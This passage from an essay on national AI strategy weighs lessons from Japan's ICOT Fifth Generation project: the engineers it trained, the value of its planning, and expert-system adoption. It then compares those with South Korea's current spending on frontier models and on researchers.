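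Language models are a safer choice than logic programming was, because they already work and have more than a billion users. Research that tries to replace them is riskier. Progress is also much faster now, so a seven-year AI programme could lose its purpose in its first year, whereas ICOT had several years before it was obvious that ordinary computers would catch up.

### The people who remain

ICOT's most useful result may have been the engineers it trained. Companies lent it young engineers for about three years at a time, so perhaps 370 people filled its 100 places over eleven years. This estimate is consistent with a New York Times article of June 1992, quoted by Watkins of San José State University, which reported that the project had trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science. A total in the thousands is plausible only if it includes people who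 worked on the project from inside their own companies. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, considered the planning the most valuable part of the project, because it brought the country's experts together and gave Japanese industry a shared view of where computing was going.

An American panel chaired by Feigenbaum found that Japanese companies had caught up with American ones in using expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions, according to Stanford University News Service's *Japan's use of artificial intelligence equals U.S*. One maker of prefabricated houses estimated that its investment of about $3.5 million in the technology was saving it $8 million a year. How much ICOT contributed to this progress is unclear. Feigenbaum gave much of the credit to large companies such as Hitachi and Fujitsu, which offered the software and technical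 support, but both had also sent engineers to ICOT.

Training people may benefit a country less today. ICOT's engineers usually went back to their Japanese employers and stayed there, whereas a Korean researcher who learns to train a frontier model can get a much higher salary in California. AI agents may also take over some of the work that researchers learn to do. Even so, a country with no experienced researchers can't judge a foreign model, repair its own or notice that a project is using the wrong method. Only about 0.5% of South Korea's frontier model funding is for people.
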